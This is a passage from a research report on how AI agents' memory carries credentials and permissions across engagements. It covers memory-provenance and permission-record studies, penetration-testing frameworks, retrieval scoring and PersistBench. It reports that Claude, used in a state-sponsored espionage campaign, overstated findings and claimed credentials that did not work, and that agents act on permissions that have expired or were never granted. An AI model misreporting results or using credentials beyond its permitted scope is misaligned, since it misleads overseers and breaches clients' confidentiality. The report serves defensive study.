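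In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 350 pairs of histories based on customer-service conversations. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it in one, while in the other it comes from a tool, a document or the assistant and the user never confirms it. Under the test's rules, the agent may act on the claim, for example by changing the user's profile, only if the user stated it. They tested seven models, each with the same seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta (the successor to MemGPT).

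In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some unconfirmed claims as though the user had made or approved them; in the other, it omitted them all. On average across the 49, the models omitted 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their source and kept 17.8% without it. About two-thirds of the claims they kept had therefore lost their source. The models avoided most errors by omitting the claims, and a security agent told to record its findings may omit fewer. When models had to keep the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

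When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and then acted on them, it took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases. After another model labeled each memory with the kind of source it came from, that number fell to zero with no loss of legitimate work. In a separate test with ready-made memories, naming the source in the memory's text cut the rate of prohibited actions from 50.3% to 40.5%, while adding a correct label cut it to 5.8%.

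A source label would not be enough for Client A's password, however, because the right person gave the agent permission to use it and that permission later expired. Cerruti and colleagues tested this problem with two models. One reads an organisation's messages and keeps a record of who may do what. The other sees only this record and has to handle requests. In the cybersecurity part, each permission covers particular machines, actions and dates for one customer and one incident. Half the requests differ from a permitted one in a single respect, such as the machine or the time. The tasks involve responding to security incidents rather than testing a client's defences, but the permissions contain the same elements as the scope of an engagement.

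The table shows the share of unauthorised requests that the second model carried out, averaged over seven models that kept the record and two that acted on it.

| How the first model kept the record | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Free text, updated after each batch of messages | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
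| Structured form, written once from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Structured form, updated after each batch | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| Structured form, updated and rebuilt from the full history every three batches | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

Updating the record did much worse than writing it once, because the model saw only its previous record and the new messages, and so carried its mistakes forward. In procurement and finance, it often mistook a casual restatement for a new permission. In one example, a manager lets a buyer order only lunches from a caterer. An accounting record later lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments, and the model adds refreshments to what the buyer may order. In cybersecurity, the model usually failed by writing a change, such as a revocation, in a form that the software rejected, so the old permission stayed in force.

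The second model took an action in 386 of 390 trials when a structured record wrongly allowed it, and in 1 of 390 when the record was corrected. By contrast, So and colleagues' agents almost never used another person's credential when the notes read as accounts of earlier sessions. The results probably differ because Cerruti and colleagues' agents had a record that appeared to give permission. Rewriting "we logged in for Client A" as "the backup account is available" could produce the same difference in behavior.

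An agent can also treat entries in its own log as permission. When Cerruti and colleagues added the second model's decisions to the history, the first model created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The effect on unauthorised actions was small, under three percentage points.

### How well a careful rewrite can do

Good condensing can make permissions clearer than the original messages do. Cerruti and colleagues also gave the acting models the complete cybersecurity history with no summary, and the models carried out 43 of 128 unauthorised requests (33.6%). When the models had a free-text record written in one pass from the same kind of history, they carried out 0.9%. The test with the raw history was small, but the gap is large. A firm that replaced its summaries with full logs might therefore make its agents more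 likely to exceed their scope.

Better instructions help in some cases. When Zhan and colleagues told models to preserve who made a claim and how certain it was, the share of claims stored with too much authority fell from 55.8% to 9.9%, and the models kept about as many claims as before. A similar prompt in Kwon's study cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%. Kwon also gave three models a reliable directory of clearances to check the memory against, and they made no errors. For a security firm, the equivalent would be the scope document for the current engagement.

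But an instruction can backfire. When Cerruti and colleagues told models to record only permissions from an authorised approver, unauthorised actions fell sharply in procurement and finance. In cybersecurity they rose from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the models made more formatting errors and the software rejected more of their updates. Discarding permissions from unapproved sources did not help in cybersecurity either, because the outdated permissions there had come from an authorised approver.

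Rebuilding the record from the full history reduced unauthorised actions in all three areas, but the model had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit can fade quickly. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires the firm to keep the full history, which for Client A includes the configuration file containing the password.

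## What security-testing and intrusion agents record

Anthropic and AAIF advise against putting passwords in an agent's long-term memory. Several programs for penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a client's systems with permission, store them anyway because a working password is one of the results the client is paying for. Tinyctfer, a testing agent built on Claude Code, requires the model to record a leaked credential or a confirmed weakness before doing anything else with it. SickHackShark has a similar rule. CTFSOLVER uses a separate agent to extract usernames, passwords and tokens from each web page.

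These descriptions come from *Hackers or Hallucinators*, in which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the design of such programs, usually called frameworks, and tested 13 open-source ones. Each framework tried 22 practice challenges, in which the agent has to find hidden text on a deliberately vulnerable website. The researchers and their colleagues spent four months reading more than 1,500 logs. Most runs used DeepSeek-Chat v3.2, which is well behind today's strongest models.

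### Which frameworks keep memory between tasks

Many frameworks keep their memory in the context window, often as a running summary, and lose it when the session ends. Others attach it to a plan. PTFusion builds a graph of the hosts, open ports and weaknesses it has found on the client's network. PentestGPT-v2 keeps summaries of lines of work it has set aside, and can bring them back when the agent obtains a new credential. This is useful within one engagement, since a password found late in the job may give access to a server that the agent gave up on earlier.

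Some frameworks also save experience in a database for later sessions. AutoAttacker stores successful subtasks and uses embeddings to find the one closest to a new task. VulnBot does much the same with whole tasks, then re-ranks the matches with a second model. xOffense searches its past successes when a task fails and it needs a new plan. RefPentester logs both successes and failures.

The first three store successful tasks, the design that seemed likely to collect working credentials. That inference needs fewer assumptions in security testing, where logging in is often part of the task. Peng and colleagues describe how the databases work but not what individual entries contain, so it is unclear how many entries would include a client's address or password.

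The framework most relevant to Client A and Client B is newmapta, which searches its memory before every task without waiting for the model to ask. It works as follows:

1. When an agent finishes a task, the software saves the task's description and the final answer.
2. A model evaluates the result, and the software saves the evaluation in a database file, with a quality score and suggested improvements.
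3. The software also saves the entities named in these evaluations and the relationships between them. In a security test, these would probably include hosts and accounts.
4. Before the next task, the agent searches this pool using the new task's description.
5. The software adds the matching passages to the prompt.

If the pool still held the work for Client A, a request to test Client B's backup server would be likely to match it. The description of newmapta mentions no filter by client or target. But a "task" in newmapta can be one step of a job, such as gathering information about a website, so many searches may return only earlier steps of the same job. Peng and colleagues also group newmapta with frameworks that just keep adding messages to the context window when they analyze the experiments, which suggests the pool may have played little part in practice.

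| Framework | What it saves | How the saved material returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tinyctfer | Leaked credentials and confirmed weaknesses, in note files | The model has to decide to open the notes |
| SickHackShark | Credentials, weaknesses and web requests, as notes | The software adds the notes to each call to the model |
| XBow-Comp | Weaknesses and important clues, in local files | The model reads notes from earlier attempts at the same challenge |
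| VulnBot | Successful tasks, in a vector store | The software searches for similar tasks and re-ranks them |
| newmapta | Task descriptions, answers, evaluations and entities | The agent searches before each task |

XBow-Comp's notes persist between sessions, but the model reads only the notes about the challenge it is starting. If each client were a separate challenge, the model would not read Client A's notes when testing Client B.

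### Notes that agents write and never read

Tinyctfer's model often wrote notes, but Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it clearly read any. In one, it read them at the end to summarise its work. In the other, the notes led it back to an approach that was not working, and it wasted a lot of text on repeated attempts. Another framework, CHYing, has a tool for saving successful findings, but its developers never connected the tool to any agent.

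In designs like Tinyctfer's, the agent is likely to store a password, but the chance that the password later reaches the context window could be very low. SickHackShark's notes reach the model every time. Peng and colleagues credit these notes with helping the agent combine several weaknesses in one of the challenges. Loading the notes every time makes them useful within a job, but it would also expose any password in them during the next job if nobody cleared them.

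A stronger model might consult its notes more often. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.6 in XBow-Comp, the agent began handing work to a helper agent that the weaker model had never called, though it was always available. Note-reading could change in the same way, so the two Tinyctfer logs are a poor guide to current agents.

Frameworks also differ in what they keep when the context window fills up. H-Pentest scores old messages before a model summarises them. It adds points for recency and for words such as "success" or "vulnerability", and subtracts points for words such as "failure" or "error". A report that Client A's password worked would probably score well, but a reminder that the password was for Client A only would gain nothing from its wording. H-Pentest uses this scoring only within the current run. A framework that used it for persistent memory would tend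 to keep credentials and lose the limits on their use.

### Reference libraries and past targets

Six of the frameworks can consult a knowledge base, which is a collection of general material on security testing. Peng and colleagues ran each of them with and without it. Four scored higher without it:

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
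| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the points awarded, LuaN1ao's gain came from about two more successful runs out of 44, and Cruiser's from about seven.

The knowledge bases hold reference material, such as descriptions of common weaknesses, and not records of earlier targets, so none of this measures carryover. The experiment does suggest that text which doesn't fit the target can mislead an agent. Cruiser's knowledge base includes a list of common passwords. According to the logs, the examples in it narrowed the agent's guesses, and the agent got stuck at simple login pages. Without the list, it found the right username and password through its own tests.

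An old client's password might distract an agent in a similar way, but a note that names the other client gives the agent a reason not to try the password, which a list of common passwords does not. Agents also seldom looked anything up. Only half of LuaN1ao's 44 logs contained a completed search of the knowledge base, and searches made up at most 1.8% of the tool calls in any log.

### Experiments that begin with an empty memory

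*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT, one of the best-known frameworks. In the newer version, one model chooses the next task and another carries it out, each in a fresh session. A database records the run. Every observation in it must be an exact, unbroken piece of real output, which stops the models from inventing findings. This rule would also preserve Client A's password exactly.

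The planning model receives only six recent observations from this database, plus any others that the current work depends on and a limited amount of history. An older finding can therefore remain in storage for the rest of the run without returning to the context window. This limit is based on recency and relevance to the work, so it would hide many old details regardless of whether the agent had permission to see them.

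Lovelace and colleagues tested whether better recall would help by copying each observation into notes that the planning model could consult before exploring further. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three practice machines in every counted trial, with or without the notes. It never repeated an exploration task, so there was no forgetting for the notes to correct. The result might differ on longer jobs, where the planning model would lose access to more findings.

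The older version, which ran a weaker model, did fail. In the three failed runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent had found information that suggested how to proceed but did not act on it. In one, it had found a credential but did not recognise it as one. A detail can therefore reach the context window and go unused, even when it belongs to the current target and the agent is looking for it.

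The added notes lasted for only one trial, and the researchers also turned off Claude Code's built-in memory. This is sensible in a test of skill, because an agent that remembered the previous trial could repeat the answer, but it also rules out carryover between trials. Peng and colleagues compared scores, costs and causes of failure. Neither study reports directly measuring how often details from one target appeared in work on another.

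### The records of two intrusion campaigns

Intruders use similar records without the permission of the people they target. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude kept structured text files throughout, which listed:

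- the services it had discovered
- the credentials it had collected
- the data it had extracted
- the techniques it had used and how far the attack had progressed.

The files let Claude resume work after an interruption and let one human operator take over from another. Claude kept track of its progress in a campaign across sessions spanning several days.

Claude often overstated its findings and at times claimed to have credentials that did not work. If such a claim went into the files, a later session would have had trouble telling it from a true one. A store can therefore contain invalid credentials, and retrieval would return them as readily as valid ones.

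Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar record kept by another group, GTG-10007. These Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. They saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each engagement and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could resume a campaign with everything the agents had gathered so far.

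These reports are the clearest evidence that agents in real operations keep the details discussed here and reuse them in later sessions. They mostly describe agents reusing details within a single campaign, as in the Monday and Tuesday sessions for Client A, rather than carrying them from one engagement to another.

Anthropic does not describe a password or address from one organisation coming up unexpectedly during work on another. GTG-10007's searches for new targets come closest to this. After each round, the group's software added the findings to a lasting project memory and used them to expand the list of targets for the next round, so information about earlier targets influenced which systems the agents examined later. But the rounds belonged to one continuing programme, and their purpose was to expand the list.

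Two other groups in the 2026 report did use one victim's credentials in operations against others. People linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. The other group, GTG-50020, switched automatically to its victims' AI keys when it obtained them. In both cases the stolen keys gave the attackers computing power at someone else's expense, but not access to the other organisations' systems. Anthropic does not attribute the reuse of the keys to a search of an agent's memory.

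Intruders also appear to separate their records. GTG-50020 kept a scope file for each target. Anthropic reports that in the 2025 campaign, Claude kept a separate context for each operation when it worked on several at once. Anthropic does not explain how this separation worked, or whether a new operation could read the files of a finished one.

Neither the 2025 report nor the cyber section of the 2026 report shows an agent's memory carrying information from one engagement to another. This is only weak evidence that it did not happen, because Anthropic was investigating misuse, describes selected cases, and had no particular reason to check which victim each retrieved detail came from. The groups also had no clients whose information they were obliged to keep apart. If one client's password appears in another client's test, a security firm has breached confidence, but an intruder might see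 this as a harmless mistake or even a useful lead.

### Passwords in the files of coding agents

Larger counts of stored credentials come from coding agents. As described earlier, Claude Code's settings files can hold passwords from approved commands, and some of these files have ended up in public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. The files contained 2,539 secrets, spread over 1,994 of the repositories, or about 2%. The secrets included database passwords, keys to cloud services and logins that gave full control of a server.

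The security company Lakera ran a smaller scan of npm packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to use. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that programmers can include the settings file in a package without noticing. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), the scan covered about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Of those, 30 (7%) contained working credentials.

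Both scans covered only files that people had published, usually by mistake, so neither percentage is an estimate for users in general. The two companies may also have counted secrets differently. Claude Code sets Git, the software that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file, but Apiiro notes in its report that this setting isn't carried over with the project, for example when someone copies it to another machine. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to the findings by saying that people had created and checked in the exposed files by hand.

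The counts show that passwords can stay on disk in a settings file long after a task, but they don't show that an agent retrieved any of them into the model's context window in a later task.

Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and the notes agents write when handing over work. A later session is much more likely to read these, but Cybernews gives no separate count for them. Apiiro adds that two common scanning tools mostly miss passwords typed within commands, because the tools look for standard key formats and a password can be an ordinary word. Codex's memory filter also looks for common patterns, so it may have the same gap.

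In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer says he looked through the memory of the coding agents he was using and was surprised by how much sensitive information they had kept. He says developers give these agents keys and credentials, much of which ends up in long-term memory as plain text. Latimer runs the software company Vectorize and has a commercial interest in the subject. His account shows that the problem exists, but he gives no figures on how common it is.

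Latimer also says that most memory products can stop one user's session from drawing on another user's memories, but that few can handle memory shared by a team or different levels of access. This limitation could easily affect a security firm. If its testers run every engagement from one account, the software treats them as a single user, so separating users doesn't keep Client A's entries out of Client B's test.

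## How similarity search selects old entries for a new task

The third premise is that retrieval ranks entries by their resemblance to the new task and ignores whether the task has permission to see them. A plain similarity search works this way by design because it compares only text. The risk to Client A's password depends on whether a search happens and on how much a client's name affects the score compared with the subject of the work.

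### Three routes into the context window

An old entry can reach the context window through an automatic search, a search the model decides to run, or a file the software loads whole.

In an automatic search, the software compares the text of the new task with stored entries and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model starts work. The testing framework newmapta does this, and so does the default setup in *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared among several users and agents. Before each attempt, that setup compares the task prompt with the situation described in each entry, then adds the closest entries until it reaches a length limit. If a tester types "test the backup server at 198.51.100.20 for Client B", the software uses that sentence as the search query, so nobody has to request a search.

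*Who Remembers What?* also describes a version in which the software puts the memory in files and tells the agent to read or search them for relevant entries. The model may not do so, as happened in Tinyctfer's logs. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, recounts that models using a memory system called Hindsight sometimes answered without calling the memory tool, so its makers switched to automatic recall before each reply. Automatic recall makes memory more dependable, but it may also bring back an old password that the model might otherwise have left in the store.

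Some memory files are loaded in full, without a search or a decision about whether to read them. Claude Code, for example, loads its memory index at the start of every conversation.

Automatic search and whole-file loading happen without a request from the user or the model. The model can also choose to run a search without the user asking for one. Some products combine these methods. Claude Code loads its index automatically, and the model decides whether to open the longer notes listed there. A line reading "backup server notes" could therefore lead the model to open Client A's file while working for Client B.

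### Cosine similarity and top-k retrieval

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the usual search procedure. The software turns the query and every entry into embeddings, and scores each entry by cosine similarity:

$$S(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query's list of numbers and *v* is the entry's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths as vectors, so that only their direction affects the score. Lists that point the same way score 1, perpendicular lists score 0 and opposite lists score −1. Top-k retrieval then returns the *k* entries with the highest scores, and the software pastes their text into the prompt.

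Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what any one of them means. Suppose an embedding had only three. The first measures how much a text concerns backup servers, the second how much it concerns login testing, and the third which client it is about, with positive numbers for Client A and negative ones for Client B. The April request to test logins on Client B's backup server then has the embedding (3, 3, −1).

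| Entry in the store | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Client A, backup server login (contains the password) | (3, 3, 1) | 0.89 |
| Client B, web login test | (0, 3, −1) | 0.73 |
| Client B, inventory of machines | (1, 0, −3) | 0.44 |

For Client A's note, the calculation is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 3 \times 3 + (-1) \times 1}{\sqrt{19} \times \sqrt{19}} = \frac{17}{19} \approx 0.89$$

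The wrong client's note ranks first. It fully matches both subjects in the query, and its score drops only slightly because it is about a different client, while each of Client B's notes misses at least one of the subjects. With *k* = 1, the agent would receive only one memory, Client A's password.

Many systems also discard entries that score below a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would drop the inventory but keep Client A's password. Raising it to 0.8 would make things worse, because it would also drop the web login note and leave only Client A's note. No threshold can remove the highest-scoring entry and keep the others. A filter that admits only entries labelled "Client B" would remove the password whatever its score, provided someone had labelled the entries correctly.

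The outcome depends on the small numbers in the third position. If the embedding gave the client three times as much weight, Client A's note would score 0.33, and Client B's notes would score 0.82 and 0.64. The threshold of 0.6 would then remove Client A's note, which contains the password. So it matters a good deal how much weight real embedding models give to a client's identity.

### Why the password comes with the passage

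The search returns a passage's full text, so a query that matches the words "backup server" also brings back the password beside them, even if the new task doesn't mention credentials. The password adds almost nothing to the score. In *Who Remembers What?*, the software compares the task only with the situation in each entry but returns the whole entry.

Top-k retrieval without a threshold also returns entries when none are relevant. Suppose the firm asks the agent to prepare Client B's invoice, and the query's embedding is (0, 0, −1). The inventory scores 0.95, the web login note 0.32 and Client A's note −0.23. With *k* = 3 and only these three entries in the store, the agent gets all of them, including the password. In a store with hundreds of entries, the top three would probably be other notes.

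Flynt measured how much unwanted material such searches return, using a test of 35 stored entries and 89 cases, each of which lists the entries a search must return or must leave out. A plain embedding search returned all of the wanted entries (a recall of 1.00), but only 9% of the entries it returned were wanted (a precision of 0.09), or about ten unwanted entries for each wanted one. Mem0 and A-MEM did about the same, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.06.

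Precision is low partly because a system that always returns ten entries cannot score above 0.1 when only one is right. A better embedding model did not help. Flynt tried three, with embeddings of 768, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, and all had the same precision.

Another part of the test resembles a change of task. A session opens on one topic, moves through eight unrelated turns and then returns to the first topic. Across these cases, 91% of what the embedding search returned came from the unrelated turns. In one case it ranked the right entry first but also returned all seven entries from those turns. The store held only 35 entries, which left the search few others to return, so it might do better with a larger store. Flynt's system, Tenure, got every case right, but he designed both the system and the test.

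### Keywords, recency and importance

Embedding search is often paired with keyword search, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The most common formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar{d}}\right)}$$

For each word *t* in the query, *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in passage *d*. The fraction rises with each repetition, but by less each time, and it is lower for passages that are longer than average. IDF gives rare words more weight. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> controls how quickly the gain from repetition shrinks, and *b* controls how much passage length matters.

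Giving rare words more weight should help separate the two clients' notes, but only once there are notes on Client B's server. "Backup" may appear in dozens of notes, while 198.51.100.20 would appear only in notes on that server, so those notes would score highly. At the start of the work for Client B, the address matches nothing, and the ranking depends on the common words. If both clients' backup software uses the same default account name, a rare word would even raise the score of Client A's note.

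Hybrid search combines the two methods. In the design that Srivastava and He describe, the software takes the top *k* entries by BM25 and the top *k* by cosine similarity, and uses every entry on either list:

$$\text{Retr}(q) = \text{Retr}^{\text{lex}}(q) \cup \text{Retr}^{\text{vec}}(q)$$

The agent can receive up to 2*k* past tasks this way. It receives Client A's note if either method ranks the note highly enough, even if keyword search ranks Client B's notes above it. Combining the methods helps an agent find what it needs. Flynt reports that an outside project, ctrl-memory, went from 9 passes on his test with keyword search to 42 with hybrid search. Adding fuzzy matching and then a filter by project raised that to 49.

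*Generative Agents* used a score with two further ingredients:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity, and importance is the model's rating from 1 to 10. Recency falls exponentially with the time since the software last retrieved the entry. Before adding the three scores, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe ranking by cosine similarity alone as the norm.

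A note from March should score lower for recency. Suppose Client A's note is the oldest of the three entries and the web login note is the newest. Suppose also that the model rated Client A's note 9 for importance because it contains a working password, the web login note 5 and the inventory 3. Client A's note gets 1 for relevance, 1 for importance and 0 for recency, a total of 2. The web login note gets 0.63, 0.33 and 1, a total of 1.96. Client A's note still ranks first, by 0.04, because its importance makes up for its age.

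Two features of the formula could make carryover more likely. Retrieving an entry resets its recency, so if a search retrieved the password in April, it would rank higher in the next search. The rescaling also gives the best match a relevance of 1 even if it is a poor match, so a reader can't tell from the final score when nothing in the store fits.

### Names, addresses and exclusions

In *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) tested how well embeddings distinguish one business or person from another. They made up 2,000 sets of three records. In one set, the first record is Horizon Technologies Limited at 28 King Street, London. The second gives the same company and address in abbreviated form, and the third gives a company of the same name at an address in Manchester. A good embedding should put the first record clearly closer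 to the second than to the third.

Two widely used embedding models scored the true match at least 0.1 higher than the false one in only 61% and 64% of the sets. After further training on similar examples, they did so in 99% and 93%. The training and test records were constructed the same way, so the gain on real records would probably be smaller. Still, the result suggests that training can make embeddings represent identity, and that standard training does little to encourage this.

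Embedding models seem to have more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 of them could retrieve the text with the right numerical detail. They averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. The published results don't cover IP addresses, but a model that can't tell four-digit numbers apart is unlikely to reliably distinguish 192.0.2.15 from 198.51.100.20.

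*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes embeddings as generally weak on rare names and serial numbers. An embedding often captures what kind of thing a query asks for, such as a place, but not which one. Internal server names are an extreme case of rare names. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) likewise reports that BM25 beat embeddings on queries about particular people or things but did worse on abstract queries.

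Developers want both methods because each can find matches that the other misses. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a study of place names, explains that embeddings connect "OKC" with Oklahoma City, which a search for shared characters can't do. The character search easily matches the misspelling "Montegomery" to Montgomery, but an embedding may not.

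Telling the search what to leave out can backfire. Kim, Myung and Han (2026) point out in *E-SENS* that an excluded subject still appears in the text of the query, so the search may rank documents about it highly. In the three-number example, suppose that adding "not Client A" to the request cancels out the number for the client and makes the query (3, 3, 0). The score of Client A's note then rises from 0.89 to 0.97, and the web login note's score falls from 0.73 to 0.67.

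Kim and colleagues tested a remedy on ExcluIR, a set of queries that ask for one thing and rule out another. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) describes the set as 3,452 queries, each with two documents that a search should put in the right order. The remedy is to write a second, short query for the excluded subject and subtract each document's similarity to it from that document's score. With all four embedding models tested, the search returned fewer excluded documents, but subtracting more also lost some of the wanted ones. Subtracting similarity to "Client A" would lower the score of a note that names Client A more than the score of a passage that contains the password but no longer includes the name.

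None of these studies used security notes, but together they suggest that the first version of the worked example, in which the client is a minor detail, is more realistic than the version with triple weight.

### Alike in wording, different in permission

People who worry about carryover often speak of details returning in an "unrelated" task. The word can mean that the new task has no permission to use the old entry, or that the two tasks don't resemble each other. Similarity search responds only to the second, so there are four cases:

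| | The new task resembles the old one | The new task does not resemble the old one |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission covers the entry** | Tuesday's session for Client A. The search finds the password, as it should. | A rule about Client A's systems that shares no words with the day's task. The search may miss it. |
| **Permission does not cover the entry** | Client B's backup test. The search is likely to return the password. | Client B's invoice. The search probably returns something else, unless the store is small. |

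The lower-left case is the hard one, because a search that is better at finding useful experience is also more likely to find Client A's note. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues found another customer's record among the five best matches in 86 of 115 tasks. Customers of the same shop tend to ask for similar things. An agent that moves from testing backup servers to writing invoices is less likely to retrieve such a record, but loading the whole file removes that protection.

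The upper-right case can make the lower-left case worse. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes entries that are essential to a request but don't resemble it, because recognizing the connection takes knowledge that similarity search doesn't use. For example, a note might say that all access granted in the first quarter ended on March 31. The note mentions neither backups nor logins, so a search for Client B's task could return the password but miss the note, which means the password must no longer be used.

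Zhang and colleagues put the difference between relevant and admissible entries into a formula, in which *A*(*m*, *x*) is 1 if memory *m* is admissible for request *x* and 0 if it isn't. A failure is then

$$\text{rank}(S(q, v_m)) \le k \;\;\text{and}\;\; A(m, x) = 0$$

Similarity search can rank an entry among the top *k* even when the agent should not use it, because the similarity score does not depend on whether the agent is allowed to use the entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents, because the system used similarity to decide which notes were eligible.

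A permission rule can work without any reference to similarity. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, attaches to each entry the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software admits the entry to a later conversation only if everyone there belongs to that set:

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

*V*(*C*) is the set of people in the current conversation, and Aud(*F*) is the entry's original audience. If the software can't identify who is present, it admits only public entries. It admitted no forbidden entries in 79 invented scenarios, which follows from the rule as long as the software applies it everywhere.

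This rule would solve only part of the security firm's problem. If someone from Client B were in the conversation, the software would block Client A's note. But a tester usually works alone with the agent, and if the same tester handled both clients, the rule would allow the note because that tester was present when the agent recorded the password. Liu intends this, since the agent's owner is supposed to be able to recall everything. The firm needs a separate check on whether the agent may use an entry in a particular engagement, even when the tester is allowed to see it.

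### PersistBench: memories from the wrong part of a user's life

*PersistBench* tests whether chat assistants misuse memories that have no place in the current conversation. Each case has a question and a set of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. The test has 500 cases in three groups:

- 200 in which memories from one part of the user's life, such as health, should not affect a question about another, such as work
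- 200 in which the memories contain the user's beliefs and the right answer doesn't depend on them
- 100 in which the assistant needs a memory to answer well.

Software repeatedly varied the memories and questions to find combinations that made models fail, and people then checked every case. In the main experiment, the assistant had all the memories in its context window. For the first two groups, another model graded three answers to each question, and a case counted as a failure if any of the three misused a memory.

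Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on cases with memories from the wrong domain, about 97% on cases testing whether the model agrees too readily with the user's beliefs, and 16.5% on cases that required using a memory properly. Failure rates on the wrong-domain cases ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The cases were chosen for being difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

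The researchers also swapped the memory sets among the cases at random, so that most memories were unrelated to the question. Failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. All the memories were still in the context window, so search did not cause the drop. Models are apparently less likely to misuse a detail that has no connection with the task. For the firm, Client B's invoice is therefore safer than Client B's backup test, because search is less likely to retrieve it and the model is less likely to misuse it if it is retrieved.

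Some failures began when the question and a memory shared an exact detail, such as a name, an ID code or a quotation. In one case, a user asks about a distant friend who said, "I just need some space to figure things out". A stored memory has the user's former partner saying the same words during a breakup, and models gave advice as though the friendship were ending too. Only 10 of the 200 cases involved an exact match, but models failed on about half of them. In 50 cases, the question and the memory shared only a broad theme, such as sadness or money.

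### What a stricter search costs

The researchers then gave five models only the memories found by a search, instead of the full set, and had them answer the questions. One version of the search included a memory only if its cosine similarity to the question passed a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 0.6. In the other, GPT-OSS-20B read the memories and selected which ones to pass to the answering model.

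| How the assistant got its memories | Misused a memory from the wrong domain | Failed to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | 0% | 97% |
| All memories loaded | 50% | 19% |
| Memories chosen by a second model | 31% | 27% |

The highest threshold stopped the leaks by removing almost everything, which is nearly the same as turning memory off. It also cut excessive agreement with the user from 88% to 14%. The second model balanced leaks and useful recall better but hardly reduced excessive agreement. GPT-OSS-20B is small, and a stronger model might choose better.

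A threshold of 0.6 removed nearly all the useful memories here but kept two of the three notes in the worked example. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because embedding models spread their scores differently and the scores in the example are made up. A firm would have to test different thresholds with its own model to choose one.

Thresholds also look more effective in these results than they would in the case of Client A. The harmful memories in *PersistBench* come from a different domain than the question, so a strict enough threshold removes them. Client A's note comes from the same domain and may well be the closest match in the store. If so, raising the threshold would remove the useful notes first. A model that chooses the entries could do better if the note still included the words "Client A only", since it could read the restriction. If an earlier rewrite had dropped those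 words, the model would have little more information than the embedding search.

The researchers also tested instructions for using memories. Telling models to ignore memories by default reduced both misuse and useful recall, while telling them to personalise every answer increased both. Asking them to separate directly relevant memories from the rest, in wording that software had refined by trial and error, worked better than either. Most of its benefit appeared in two of the five models.

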